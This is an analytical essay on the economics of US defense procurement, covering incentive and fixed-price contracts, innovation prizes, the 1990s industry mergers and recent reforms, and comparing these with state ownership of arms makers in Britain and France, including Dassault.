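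Government capital gave some contractors a further advantage. A company that buys a specialized factory for one customer is vulnerable because the customer can demand a lower price once the money is spent. Boeing largely avoided this danger with the B-47 bomber. Moore reports that in 1952 the company owned fixed assets worth only $14 million, while its sales subject to profit review were $737.5 million. The government owned most of the plant Boeing used for the bomber, so Boeing had little of its own money at risk if the Pentagon demanded a lower price.

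### The reward for saving

An incentive contract is meant to make the contractor care about cost after the bargaining is over. Moore found that the government usually took 80 percent of any overrun or saving and the contractor 20 percent, with a target profit of 7 or 8 percent. If the target cost is $100 million and the target profit $8 million, then, in millions:

profit = 8 + 0.2 × (100 − actual cost)

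An overrun to $120 million cuts the profit to $4 million, and a saving of $10 million raises it to $10 million. Moore thought these differences were often too small to make close attention to costs worthwhile, and suggested equal shares for larger overruns and savings. With equal shares, the overrun to $120 million would turn the profit into a $2 million loss.

The formula also rewards a contractor for negotiating a high target. Suppose the contractor persuades the Pentagon to set the target at $110 million, with the same 8 percent profit, and then spends the $100 million it always expected to spend. It earns $8.8 million + $2 million = $10.8 million, more than it would have earned by actually saving $10 million. Moore found that 74 percent of the incentive contracts in his sample came in below target, but this may only mean that the targets were loose. Fisher (1968), in *A Reappraisal of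 Incentive Contracting Experience*, concluded that the government would need more competition and better cost estimates of its own to bring the targets down.

The Pentagon's habit of basing new prices on past costs further weakened the reward for cutting them. A contractor that cuts its cost from $100 million to $90 million earns an extra $2 million now, but its 8 percent profit on each later batch falls from $8 million to $7.2 million. After three of those batches, it has lost more than it gained. Acquisition Talk's *What profits should we be willing to pay defense firms?* (2019) similarly notes that a contractor that negotiates a cost twice as high earns twice the profit.

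Some spending that looks wasteful on one contract also helps the contractor win the next. Scherer found that contractors hoarded engineers and skilled workers they didn't currently need, and did work themselves that specialist suppliers could have done more efficiently. Under the 80/20 formula, $1 million of extra engineers costs the contractor only $200,000 in profit, and under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract it costs nothing. *Incentives and R&D contracting*, a 1964 RAND paper, also argued that officials put too much weight on contractors' short-run profit.

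### Profit as a prize

Profits above the competitive level seem to reflect the Pentagon's weak position, but they may also encourage innovation, as Rogerson (1989) argued in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*. The Pentagon wants companies to come up with better weapons, but it can't easily write a contract for an idea that nobody has had yet. Instead, it can let the company with the best design earn unusually high profits on production. Those profits act as a prize, and companies invest in new designs to win it.

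The prize comes largely from a delay in setting prices. Dominy and colleagues illustrate this with the F-22 fighter. Each yearly batch took two or three years to build, so officials negotiated the next batch or two before they knew what the first had cost. If a contractor with fixed-price contracts spends $5 million on new tools that save $10 million a batch, and the Pentagon takes two batches to adjust the price, the contractor keeps $20 million in savings, or $15 million after paying for the tools. This is a much stronger reward than the 80/20 formula gives, and it doesn't require the contractor to lie about its costs.

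Rogerson estimated the size of the prizes from share prices. If two companies are equally likely to win a contract that will bring $200 million in extra profit, investors should already have added about $100 million to the value of each. When the Pentagon announces its choice, the winner's value should rise by $100 million and the loser's should fall by the same amount, so the two changes add up to the prize. Rogerson applied this method to twelve major aerospace projects and found that the prizes were large.

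The method depends on isolating the effect of the announcement. If news of the winner leaks earlier, the change on the day will be too small, and other company news can hide the effect. Boll (1999), in *Survey of DoD Profit Policy and Further Analysis of the Estimation Theory*, tried the method on contracts for four missiles and got no conclusive result, which he attributed to the small number of contests. Rogerson's evidence is also better at showing that the prizes existed than that they were the right size, because investors would react the same way to profits that the Pentagon had failed to bargain down.

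There is better evidence that companies tried to win these prizes. When the Air Force began the competition that led to the F-22, seven teams reportedly each spent about $100 million of their own money on proposals. Northrop reached the final round, lost to Lockheed, and wrote off $139 million in 1989 and 1990. If companies spend this much to compete, the industry as a whole may keep little of the prize money.

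The government also paid for part of this effort, including research that contractors recorded as company-funded. Contractors could charge some of their own research and bidding costs to their military contracts as overhead, up to a ceiling negotiated each year. Most spent more than the ceiling, but in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* (1988), Lichtenberg found that higher spending raised later ceilings. In the long run, the government paid about 41 cents of each extra dollar they spent.

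The winner has no reason to keep performing unless the prize remains at risk. If an aircraft's development goes badly, the Pentagon can buy fewer planes. But the government often buys only a few satellites, under a single contract that covers both development and construction. Dominy and colleagues found that companies competing for satellite contracts tended to promise radical designs and schedules they couldn't meet. This fits Rogerson's theory, although satellites may also be harder to build.

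Under this theory, the Pentagon faces a tradeoff, because a second source lowers the price of the current weapon but also shrinks the prize for inventing the next one. Officials also have no rule for choosing how large the prize should be. Rogerson (1992), in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, pointed out that the profit regulations did not explicitly recognize rewarding innovation as a purpose of profit.

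### Two parties or one?

The bargaining over prices and Rogerson's prize are both strong evidence against Melman's view that the contractors were divisions of one enterprise. Bargaining requires two parties with separate interests. Two divisions of General Motors might argue over the price of an axle, but the same shareholders own both. If the Pentagon paid $115 million for the missiles instead of $105 million, $10 million went from taxpayers to the contractor's shareholders. Rogerson's prize also depends on private owners who can keep it. The head of an arsenal might be promoted for a good design, but an arsenal has no share price that rises when it wins a contract.

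However, the two sides' interests may converge if the Pentagon needs the contractor to survive. Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, said the government would at times protect a contractor from catastrophic loss to preserve the defense industry (remarks reprinted in Acquisition Talk, *Monopsony, bailouts, and regulations*, 2019). Congress did this in 1971 by guaranteeing loans to Lockheed. Moore also noticed that the Pentagon tended to spread its contracts to keep all the major firms in business.

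In the missile example, suppose that the contractor would close without the order and that replacing its skills later would cost the Pentagon $40 million. Buying from the rival would then cost $170 million in total, so an even split gives a price of $135 million, which is more than the rival charges but still rational for the Pentagon to pay.

The Navy went furthest in this direction, dividing work between shipyards much as an arsenal system would have. In 1994 it stopped making two yards, Bath and Ingalls, compete for each year's destroyers and began splitting the ships between them to balance their work. It kept some price competition by giving a higher fee to the yard with the lower bid. When it later cut a new class of destroyer to three ships, it gave all three to Bath and made up for the lost work at Ingalls with destroyers of an older class.

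The government and contractor staff managing a program could also share interests when nobody's survival was at stake. Williamson argued that both sides benefited from uncertainty about costs, because they could defend almost any spending. Scherer found that officials deliberately avoided pressing for lower development costs because they wanted to stay on good terms with the contractor and hoped for quicker, better work. Moore called the two sides "dancing partners." Government staff approved so many decisions that nobody could judge the contractor's efficiency separately from the government's.

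The Pentagon did not protect its contractors from turnover or swings in sales. Of the hundred largest contractors in 1961, 22 had not been on the list a year earlier. Williamson found that between 1954 and 1963, the average deviation from the sales trend was 18 percent of sales for twelve aerospace firms, compared with 7 to 11 percent for large firms in chemicals, electrical equipment, steel and aluminum. But Williamson added that a firm with idle capacity had a better chance of winning the next contract, so it could expect its troubles to be temporary.

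When the government needs a contractor to survive, it also has less control over it. Most of Galbraith's seven marks describe the firm depending on the Pentagon or taking instructions from it. The fourth, having no competitors, makes the Pentagon depend on the firm. A company with all seven would depend on the Pentagon's business, but the Pentagon could not easily replace the company. The Pentagon could therefore set the company's accounting rules and still have to pay close to the company's asking price.

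## Did reforms turn the contractors back into market firms?

From the 1960s on, Pentagon officials repeatedly tried to make weapons buying work more like an ordinary market, usually by changing the contracts. Their attempts test the semi-nationalization argument. A company that cuts costs when it can keep the savings, and whose owners lose money when it performs badly, is still a business, however much paperwork its customer demands. If the contractors had become parts of the state, new contract terms should have made little difference to them.

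### Incentive contracts

In 1962 McNamara's Pentagon rewrote its procurement regulations to discourage cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Their share of defense spending fell from 36.8 percent in fiscal 1960 to 10.4 percent in 1967, while the share of firm-fixed-price contracts rose from 31.4 to 56.3 percent. Overruns became smaller and less frequent. McNamara told Congress that costs would be 10 percent lower under incentive contracts than under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts.

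Fisher (1968), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting*, doubted the savings were real, because a contractor could also finish below its target cost by negotiating a high one. Fisher tested this on 1,007 Air Force contracts for major weapons, completed in fiscal years 1959 to 1966 and worth nearly $15.7 billion. If the incentives were making contractors thriftier, the savings should have been larger where the incentives were stronger, but Fisher found no such relationship.

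Contractors had an understandable reason to want high targets. Incentive contracts exposed them to more risk, and the Pentagon couldn't openly compensate them with very high profit rates because Congress and the public would have objected. A high target gave them the same reward less visibly.

Some officials hoped to set realistic targets by improving their own cost estimates. But most of the contracts in their records had been awarded without competition, and many were cost-plus-fixed-fee, so estimates based on them would include the inefficiency of those contracts. Even good records would show what a weapon cost at an average company, whereas competition would tend to select a company with lower costs.

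The reform probably did little to lower costs, but the contractors still behaved like private companies, taking the most profitable course the contract offered. The Pentagon had no other bidder's price to compare with the target, which would have shown whether it was inflated.

### The C-5A

Under total package procurement, companies competed for a weapon's development and production together, at prices agreed before anyone had built it. This was an attempt to set the production price while companies still had competitors. A company could no longer bid low on development and recover the money later as the only producer.

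The Air Force used the method for the C-5A, a giant transport plane. Lockheed won the contract in 1965 by offering to build 115 planes for about $1.9 billion, well below Boeing's $2.3 billion. The Air Force estimated that the whole program, including engines and spare parts, would cost $3.4 billion. In November 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost expert in the Air Force, told Senator Proxmire's subcommittee that the program was on course to run about $2 billion over budget. The Air Force abolished his job a year later.

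The contract weakened Lockheed's reason to control costs. The company was to build the planes in two batches, and a formula raised the price of the second if the first cost much more than expected. The formula was meant to protect Lockheed from a disastrous misjudgment, but beyond a certain point the second batch's price rose faster than the overrun.

In a simplified version, each batch has a target cost of $1 billion, and every dollar spent on the first batch beyond $1.3 billion adds two dollars to the price of the second. If the first batch costs $1.4 billion instead of $1.3 billion, the company absorbs another $100 million but can charge $200 million more for the second batch. It comes out $100 million ahead if the government still orders the second batch.

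The Pentagon cut Lockheed's C-5A program to 81 planes, and in 1971 it replaced the fixed price with a contract that reimbursed Lockheed's costs but left the company with a loss of $200 million. That was a serious loss for shareholders, but holding Lockheed to the original terms might have bankrupted it, so officials in effect negotiated how much it would lose. The loan guarantee that Congress approved the same year was mainly meant to address problems with Lockheed's L-1011 airliner.

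The military services also undermined total package procurement by making so many changes to the weapons that it was hard to say who had caused an overrun. And because switching to another company would cause delays, they were reluctant to enforce the fixed prices meant to discipline contractors.

### Prototypes before production

Packard, who became Deputy Defense Secretary in 1969, strongly disliked total package procurement. That year GAO surveyed 38 major weapons programs and found cost estimates already 50 percent above the original contract figures. Packard set up a council to review each major weapon at three points between its definition and its production. He also urged the services to build and test prototypes instead of relying on paper studies.

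The Air Force, for example, had Fairchild and Northrop each build an attack plane, flew both, and chose Fairchild's A-10 in 1973. It used the same method to choose General Dynamics' F-16 over a Northrop fighter. The Air Force could now compare working aircraft, much as an airline would, but the competition ended once it picked a winner.

In a 1979 study for the Pentagon, *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness*, Dews, Smith and colleagues examined 32 programs of the 1970s. The services were testing more before they made major decisions, but costs still grew by roughly 20 percent. A later study of 197 programs, cited by Searle and Vickery, found that cost growth averaged 20 percent and did not change significantly between 1960 and 1990.

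Packard tried again in 1985, when President Reagan put him in charge of a commission on defense management. Searle and Vickery looked at 269 contracts from 1988 to 1995 and found that changes based on the commission's recommendations had not reduced the average overrun. On development contracts, cost performance got significantly worse.

These figures measure efficiency imperfectly because they compare a weapon's cost with a forecast. A company could become much more efficient and still overrun if it also bid lower. But the figures show that three decades of reform did not end the optimistic estimates that had helped companies win contracts and the military services get their programs approved.

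### Fixed-price development

In the 1980s the Pentagon tried competition and fixed prices again. Buying from a second manufacturer lowered the price of some missiles already in production, but paying two companies to develop the same aircraft all the way to production was far more expensive. Officials again relied on fixed prices for development.

The A-12 was a stealthy attack plane for the Navy's carriers. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it under a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. A rival team led by Northrop had not submitted a final bid. The A-12 was too heavy and fell far behind schedule, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it in January 1991, before one had flown.

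The Pentagon canceled the order as any dissatisfied customer would, but it was much more cautious about collecting the debt. The government demanded that the companies return about $1.35 billion in progress payments, then agreed a month later to postpone collection, partly because of their financial condition. The dispute went through the courts until 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had since bought McDonnell Douglas, settled it with $400 million in goods and services.

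*The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins 2025) reports that in 1988 Congress barred the Pentagon from using fixed-price contracts above $10 million unless the risk was low. These contracts later came back into favor, and most major weapons programs now use some form of them.

Boeing's KC-46 tanker shows that the government can enforce a fixed-price contract. Boeing agreed in 2011 to develop the plane at a fixed price and has since lost more than $7 billion on the program. The government did not cover that loss, though it had covered much of Lockheed's. Boeing had a large airliner business and access to capital markets, so the Air Force could hold it to the contract without putting it out of business. The Pentagon finds it harder to leave a loss that large with a company that depends more on its contracts.

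### Buying commercial products

After the Cold War, reformers wanted the Pentagon to buy more goods that already had a market. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 directed agencies to prefer commercial products and exempted many of those products from the requirement for certified cost data. Ordinary customers don't audit a computer maker, because they can compare its price with a competitor's. Defense Secretary William Perry also told the services to stop using military specifications where commercial ones would do.

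One of the best results was the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The Air Force wanted to pay no more than $40,000 per kit. It told two competing companies what the kit had to do but let them decide how to make it, and McDonnell Douglas won in 1995 with a price under $20,000. The JDAM was fairly simple, and the Pentagon planned to buy tens of thousands, so it was closer to a commercial product than a bomber is.

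The commercial rules worked badly when a company had no competitor. In 1998 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had paid about $76 each for setscrews that had previously cost 57 cents. The supplier had listed them in a commercial catalog. A catalog price is useful evidence of a fair price only if other customers buy enough of the part at that price. For parts that only the military needed, exempting suppliers from providing cost data removed one check on the price without adding competition.

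### From about fifty companies to five

The number of large contractors fell sharply in the 1990s. The usual explanation begins with a 1993 dinner at the Pentagon, later called the Last Supper. Perry, then Deputy Defense Secretary, told 20 to 25 industry leaders that the shrinking budget could not support all their companies and encouraged them to merge. *Merger Mania* (Korb 1996) reports that the annual value of military mergers rose from about $300 million in 1991 to $14.2 billion in 1993.

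The government also paid for some of the reorganization. In July 1993 John Deutch, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, ruled that companies could charge restructuring costs, such as moving equipment and closing factories, to contracts transferred in a merger. Korb, a former assistant defense secretary, considered this a secret change of policy. Congress found out by accident nine months later. The Nixon administration had refused a similar request, and the first Bush administration had refused Hughes when it asked for $112 million after buying General Dynamics' missile business. Under the new policy, the Pentagon paid Hughes $121.4 million for the same merger.

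Hughes made that purchase in 1992, before the dinner and Deutch's ruling, so neither can have caused it. Martin Marietta also agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business in 1992. That year Donald Yockey, Deutch's predecessor, told executives that restructuring was inevitable but that the Pentagon would not choose the survivors.

Mullins argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. By one estimate, the number of companies supplying goods to the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987, even during Reagan's buildup. The economist Hensel found that the frequency of defense mergers correlated more closely with mergers in the whole economy than with Pentagon spending. This fits a market explanation, but the correlation doesn't show how many of the mergers would have gone ahead if the Pentagon had objected.

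The subsidies look too small to have driven the mergers. Korb reported that Lockheed Martin expected at least $1 billion from the government. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) gives the Pentagon's own estimates of its savings and its share of the costs:

| Merger | Savings expected | Costs expected | Savings realized | Costs paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | $2,676 million | $406 million | $1,407 million | $50 million |
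| Hughes and General Dynamics' missile business | $506 million | $133 million | $506 million | $121 million |
| Northrop, Grumman and Vought | $263 million | $47 million | $113 million | $18 million |
| All seven mergers studied | $4,118 million | $856 million | $2,462 million | $315 million |

The last two columns cover the period through August or December 1997. The $315 million paid by then was about 2 percent of the value of military mergers in 1993 alone.

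The savings are less certain than the costs. Lockheed Martin, for instance, credited the merger with 1,153 job cuts in its missile and space business in 1995, although Lockheed had already planned to cut 849 jobs there. GAO thought this might have overstated that year's savings by $170 million. It agreed that the mergers had lowered operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could not separate their effect on prices from the effects of other changes.

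There was a reasonable argument for the payments. An ordinary manufacturer that spends $100 million to close a factory and saves $50 million a year recovers the money in two years. A defense contractor may lose the savings sooner, when the Pentagon bases new prices on its lower costs. GAO found that this took an average of 21 months from the announcement of a merger. A contractor that kept the savings for 21 months would gain $87.5 million, less than it had spent, so it would have no financial reason to close the factory without the payments.

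But the companies could be reimbursed for restructuring and also keep the savings on contracts they had signed at the old rates. During those 21-month periods, the Pentagon awarded the merging companies more than 600 fixed-price contracts or changes, worth about $3.9 billion. Officials could have added a clause allowing them to lower the price later, but they rarely did. They included one in a $48.5 million howitzer contract, and the government got back $1.8 million, or 3.7 percent. The same percentage of $3.9 billion would be about $145 million, but that estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single contract.

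Korb also thought the industry had exaggerated its distress. Procurement spending rose 116 percent in real terms between fiscal 1980 and 1985, then fell 60 percent by 1995, to about 14 percent below its 1980 level. During the decline, General Dynamics sold its missile, aircraft and space businesses to competitors, and its share price rose 550 percent in about five years.

The consolidation was a market outcome in that executives decided what to sell and shareholders collected the gains. But the government, as the companies' main customer, had to at least acquiesce to any large merger, and in 1998 it stopped Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. Perry later said in Federal Times' *The End of the Cold War* (2015) that the consolidation had been "overdone" and had reduced competition that the Pentagon needed.

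The mergers also made the industry less like an ordinary market. General Electric, Ford and Unisys sold their defense divisions to specialists, which they could do because they had large commercial businesses. The companies that remained depended more heavily on the government. A similar shift had begun during the Reagan buildup. The military's share of aircraft output rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985, when the military also accounted for 93 percent of American shipyards' work. Private decisions to buy, sell and specialize left the Pentagon with suppliers that looked more like the ones Galbraith had described.

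### Failed companies and protected factories

Some companies did lose their place in the industry. Curtiss-Wright held more military contracts in the Second World War than any company except General Motors. It fell behind in jets, and after the Air Force canceled its jet fighter in October 1948, it shut its airplane division and sold the assets to North American Aviation. It survived as a much smaller maker of engines and components. Fairchild won the A-10 competition, but after finishing those planes it had only a small trainer to build. The Air Force ended that program, and Fairchild closed its Long Island aircraft factory in 1987.

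These cases suggest that the government did not guarantee every contractor's survival, but it was much less willing to let important production lines close after the Cold War. Cheney tried to end several programs, including the Marines' V-22 aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, but Congress kept funding the V-22. The first Bush administration also wanted to build only one Seawolf submarine. Congress saved the second, and the Clinton administration supported a third, largely to keep the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut working until the next class of submarine was ready.

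The number of companies fell from about fifty to five, but factories consolidated less than that drop suggests, because a merger could change a factory's owner without closing it. An ordinary manufacturer with too little work closes its least efficient plant. In the defense industry, members of Congress and military planners had a say in which plants stayed open, even though shareholders owned them.

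### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has gone back to commercial buying. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to buy software faster and in more commercial ways, with other transaction agreements as a default method. These agreements, often for prototypes, are exempt from most procurement rules. The Army issued its own reform plan in April, and in November Hegseth announced broader changes to weapons buying, including efforts to keep competing suppliers for longer.

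Pentagon spending on prototypes under other transaction agreements was already rising, from $1.4 billion in fiscal 2016 to $3.7 billion in 2018, and by the early 2020s the agreements were worth more than $10 billion a year. They make it easier for a company to sell to the Pentagon without first building an accounting department to satisfy it. But if a company wins a prototype agreement in competition and completes the work, the Pentagon can give it the production contract without another competition. The Pentagon then negotiates the price with a single supplier, which earlier reforms tried to avoid, and has less information about the supplier's costs.

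A weapon started under the 2025 policies would normally take years to reach production, so most of the evidence comes from earlier uses of the same methods. Space launch is the most encouraging example. SpaceX, which also launches commercial satellites, sued in 2014 for the right to compete for military launches that the Air Force had planned to buy from a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion, the joint venture 19 worth about $5.4 billion, and Blue Origin seven worth about $2.4 billion. SpaceX's launches averaged about $211 million each and the joint venture's about $284 million, although the missions differ in difficulty. Even in this case, the Space Force had decided beforehand to divide the work among three companies.

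In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a defense company founded in 2017, and General Atomics to build competing drones that fly alongside fighters. It passed over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Both drones flew in 2025. This shows that a new company can win an important competition, but we don't yet know whether the Air Force will pay less for the aircraft over their lifetime.

The software company Palantir used one of the 1990s laws to get into the defense market. In 2016 it won a lawsuit arguing that the Army had not properly considered commercial products before deciding to develop its own intelligence software. By August 2025 the Army had combined 75 contracts for Palantir's products into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army expected bulk discounts, but the agreement may also make Palantir harder to replace.

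The new companies generally entered the defense market with investors' money and, in some cases, commercial customers. They are the kind of supplier Weidenbaum hoped to attract. Their success shows that the Pentagon can bring market firms into defense work, but not that reform has changed the older contractors. Mullins thinks looser rules will fail unless the government also rebuilds its ability to buy weapons, because high barriers to entry and secrecy will keep distorting the market. Buyers need skilled staff to tell a good commercial price from an inflated catalog price, such as the one for a 57-cent screw.

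## What did outright state ownership change in Britain and France?

The Pentagon's reforms changed the terms contractors worked under but left their shares in private hands. Britain and France bought shares in their own weapons makers, so their experience helps to show which powers a government gains only through ownership. *Lessons in Restructuring Defense Industry* (1992), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that the French state owned nearly four-fifths of the country's defense industry, directly or indirectly.

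### The French companies of 1936

In August 1936 France's left-wing Popular Front government passed a law to nationalize war industries. According to Chapman (1990), in *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry*, the air minister, Pierre Cot, wanted to own the aircraft makers partly because he could not spend enough as a customer to change them. Ministers had been trying since 1928 to get these small, scattered firms to merge and modernize. A 1935 decree even let them use defense contracts to force mergers, but the Air Ministry's budget was too small for this to work. Cot later wrote that he could hardly have reformed the industry with so little money. By contrast, the Pentagon's orders in the 1960s were large enough for it to influence companies without owning them.

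Parliament gave Cot 270 million francs instead of the 400 million he wanted. He used most of it to combine about 80 percent of the airframe industry into five regional companies in which the state held two-thirds of the shares. The engine maker Gnome-et-Rhône alone was worth 231 million francs, so he bought only minority stakes in it and one of its competitors.

The state could now appoint the head of each regional company, but Cot mostly chose men who were already running the industry. One was Marcel Bloch, who later changed his name to Dassault. Bloch ran the southwestern company for 300,000 francs a year, and his compensation for the factories and other property the state took over was put at 27.3 million francs. Like some of the other best designers, he stayed in business for himself. His design office remained private, and he earned a payment on every aircraft the state companies built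 from his designs. The companies could earn a 10 percent profit over production costs, while the state took on much of the risk, with more responsibility for meeting payrolls and raising capital.

Aircraft workers were angry that their old employers were still in charge. In early 1937 Cot gave the main union federation one seat on each company's board, but he told workers that these directors would represent the general interest, not their demands. Chapman finds that the full benefits of the new structure appeared only in 1938–39, when the government committed money to rearmament. Even with the state as an owner, the factories could not modernize until it placed orders.

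In 1945 the French state took over Gnome-et-Rhône, which became Snecma. In 1970 it merged the main descendants of the regional companies into Aérospatiale, which made airliners, helicopters and missiles. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, observes in *Les faiblesses de l'État actionnaire d'entreprises industrielles de défense* (2013) that military orders remained essential to French defense groups however much of their capital the state held.

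### Short Brothers, Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace

In March 1943 Stafford Cripps, Britain's minister of aircraft production, took over Short Brothers, a maker of bombers and flying boats, because he was dissatisfied with its management and output. Wartime regulations let him buy the shares compulsorily and install a new board, which the government could not normally have done as a customer. He left the other large aircraft builders in private hands, though they too depended on government orders.

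Rolls-Royce collapsed in February 1971, largely because of the cost of developing an engine it had promised Lockheed for the L-1011 airliner. A Conservative government that had opposed rescuing failing companies bought the engine business, which the air force could not do without. The US government handled Lockheed's side of the crisis by guaranteeing its loans. Lockheed's shareholders kept their company, while Rolls-Royce's shareholders had only a claim on whatever remained after the receiver paid the creditors.

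A Labour government created British Aerospace as part of its policy of public ownership. A 1977 act combined the British Aircraft Corporation, Hawker Siddeley's aircraft and missile businesses, and Scottish Aviation under a board that the minister appointed. But the government had already brought about a merger just by being the customer. In 1960, it used the contract for a new bomber, the TSR-2, to push several companies into combining as the British Aircraft Corporation.

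State ownership made it easier to merge companies than to close their factories. An editorial on FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, later said that nationalizing the British industry had taken months but "rationalisation has taken 20 years."

State ownership also changed which projects went ahead. Hawker Siddeley had shelved its 146 airliner in 1974 because it no longer looked profitable. State-owned British Aerospace revived it in 1978 with the government's approval. In 1992 the company wrote off about £1 billion on its regional aircraft business, but by then it was private again, so its shareholders bore the loss.

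State-owned companies continued to lobby. In 1978 the British government owned British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce and British Airways, which wanted different things. Rolls-Royce hoped to supply engines for Boeing's 757, British Airways wanted to buy that plane, and British Aerospace wanted to join the European Airbus group. The government largely gave each company what it wanted. Rolls-Royce's chairman also resented answering to the National Enterprise Board, the agency that held the state's shares. When ministers removed the company from the agency's control in 1979, the agency's entire board resigned.

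Margaret Thatcher's government sold just over half of British Aerospace in 1981 and the rest in 1985. It sold Rolls-Royce in 1987 and Short Brothers in 1989. British Aerospace bought Royal Ordnance, the former state arms factories. *Integration of the European arms industry* (McMurtry, 1990) treats that takeover as part of a wider European trend toward privatization.

### Dassault before and after

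The French fighter maker Dassault is the best test case, because it sold similar aircraft to the same air force before and after the state became a shareholder.

The French government already controlled much of what Dassault did when the company was fully private. In 1965 the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, divided up the aircraft industry's work, assigning transport aircraft, helicopters and missiles to state companies and combat aircraft and business jets to Dassault. In 1967 the government was worried about the Jaguar attack plane and asked Marcel Dassault to buy Breguet, the French company developing it. He bought 66 percent. According to Dassault Aviation's *1965-1986*, a company history, the state, as the main customer, also defined the missions of the aircraft, paid for part of their development and controlled the hourly rate used for billing. Exports needed state approval too,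 and in 1969 an embargo ended Dassault's sales of combat aircraft to Israel.

The state acquired 20 percent of the company in 1979. François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 on a program that included nationalizing Dassault, and that October Marcel Dassault's holding company gave the state another 26 percent free of charge. (Galbraith had proposed paying American shareholders with bonds.)

Some of the state's shares carried two votes. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reported that these would have given the state a theoretical majority of 55 percent. The state held 46 of every 100 shares, so if 20 of those carried a second vote and no other shares did, it would have had 66 of 120 votes, or 55 percent.

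According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government had still not used this majority by 1992, although Dassault's managers had to consider that it might. When Marcel Dassault died in 1986, the board appointed his son Serge as chairman, whereas the President of France named the chairmen of fully nationalized defense companies. Dassault also began to streamline all its sites in 1986, according to Dassault Aviation's *1986-2000*, so state control did not prevent the company from cutting back.

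Dassault also kept developing aircraft on its own initiative. It designed the Mirage 2000-5 fighter strictly for export, without state assistance. Foreign customers hesitated at first because the French Air Force did not plan to buy it, although Taiwan ordered 60 in late 1992. Northrop had the same difficulty with its self-financed F-20.

The government's failure to merge Dassault with Aérospatiale is the clearest evidence of Dassault's autonomy. The Cour des comptes calls the 1996 attempt "aborted." Moxon reports another plan, in which Aérospatiale would have absorbed the fighter business and left the family with business jets and electronics, but Dassault still makes both fighters and business jets. In 1967, when Dassault was private, it agreed to the government's request to buy Breguet. Thirty years later, with the state as a major shareholder, it avoided a merger the government wanted.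 This was probably because buying Breguet enlarged the family's business, while the merger threatened the family's control.

In 1998 the French government agreed to transfer its shares in Dassault to Aérospatiale, which was merging with the private company Matra. The new shareholder was much less reluctant to use its power than the state had been. When Dassault planned in 1999 to split into a business-jet company and a defense company, Aérospatiale Matra, which held 45.76 percent of the shares, told it to abandon the plan, Moxon reported. French company law generally requires a two-thirds vote for this kind of change, so a shareholder with more than a third can block it, as the state could have done for years.

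The French Senate's finance committee was skeptical of the takeover of Dassault from early on. *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle des entreprises publiques* (Blin, Chamant and colleagues, 1985) has an annex on the company titled "une nationalisation spectacle," a nationalization for show. That description fits most of what happened afterward, though a government can influence a company without calling a vote.

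### Did state firms perform worse?

As a private company, Dassault was widely accepted as one of the most efficient Western aircraft makers, according to a 1973 RAND report for the US Air Force. *Design to Price from the Perspective of the United States, France* (Alexander 1973) attributed its low costs to small design teams, strict budgets and deadlines, and gradual improvements to proven aircraft. Dassault's managing director calculated that the state had spent 1.58 francs on developing and tooling the Mirage III for every 100 francs of export sales. For the later Mirage F1, the figure was 8.12 francs. These figures compare public spending with sales, not profit, but they suggest that the Mirage III was a bargain.

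However, Dassault's efficiency depended partly on the state companies. The encyclopedia entry *Avions Marcel Dassault-Breguet Aviation* explains that the company deliberately subcontracted most of its production to the state-owned Sud-Aviation, which was better able to keep workers employed when orders fell. This let Dassault keep a small staff of versatile engineers. Time's *Moving In on Dassault* quotes Marcel Dassault as saying in 1976 that nationalization might not be a bad thing, because the state would "somehow find a way to maintain the labor force."

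Dassault's strategy changed at about the time the state took control. *Prospects for the French Fighter Industry in a Post-Cold War Environment* describes a shift in the early 1980s from simple, moderately priced Mirages to the Rafale, which would compete directly with the best American and Soviet fighters. The Rafale's development costs rose sharply. The French Navy would have preferred to buy the American F/A-18, but officials wanted to preserve the design teams at Dassault and Snecma. We can't attribute any of this to public ownership with much confidence, because the Pentagon also protected private design teams, and fighters were becoming more expensive everywhere.

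Comparisons between France and the United States have a similar problem. France's Leclerc tank, made by a state-owned company, was expected to cost more than $7 million, compared with about $3 million for the American M1 Abrams. But France had cut its planned order from 1,400 tanks to 800, while the United States had built thousands. The Abrams also came from government-owned plants run by a contractor, so it was not a purely private product.

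The French government paid about 40 to 60 percent of the cost of weapons development, while the American government paid about 80 percent. French companies covered the rest largely from export profits, which made France eager to sell arms abroad. The state could therefore own a company without paying for all its research, but ownership exposed it to losses if exports fell.

### What the owner could do

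| | American contractor | Dassault, 1981–98 | Fully state-owned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the chairman? | The company's board | The company's board | The government |
| Who approved large investments? | The board | The board, under state influence | The board and the government |
| Who approved arms exports? | The government | The government | The government |
| Who decided on layoffs? | Management | Management | Management, under more political pressure |
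| Who decided on mergers? | The companies, but the government could object | The family and the state had to agree | The government |
| Who bore losses? | Shareholders, unless the government helped | Private shareholders and the state | Taxpayers |
| Could it lobby the government? | Yes | Yes | Yes, often from inside |

The American government could already decide which weapons to buy, audit costs, negotiate profits, control exports and oppose mergers. It could not, as an owner could, dismiss the chief executive, veto an investment made with the company's own money, or force companies to merge. As an owner, it would also have received the profits and borne the losses. President Trump's January 2026 order on dividends and executive pay was an attempt to obtain some of an owner's powers through contracts.

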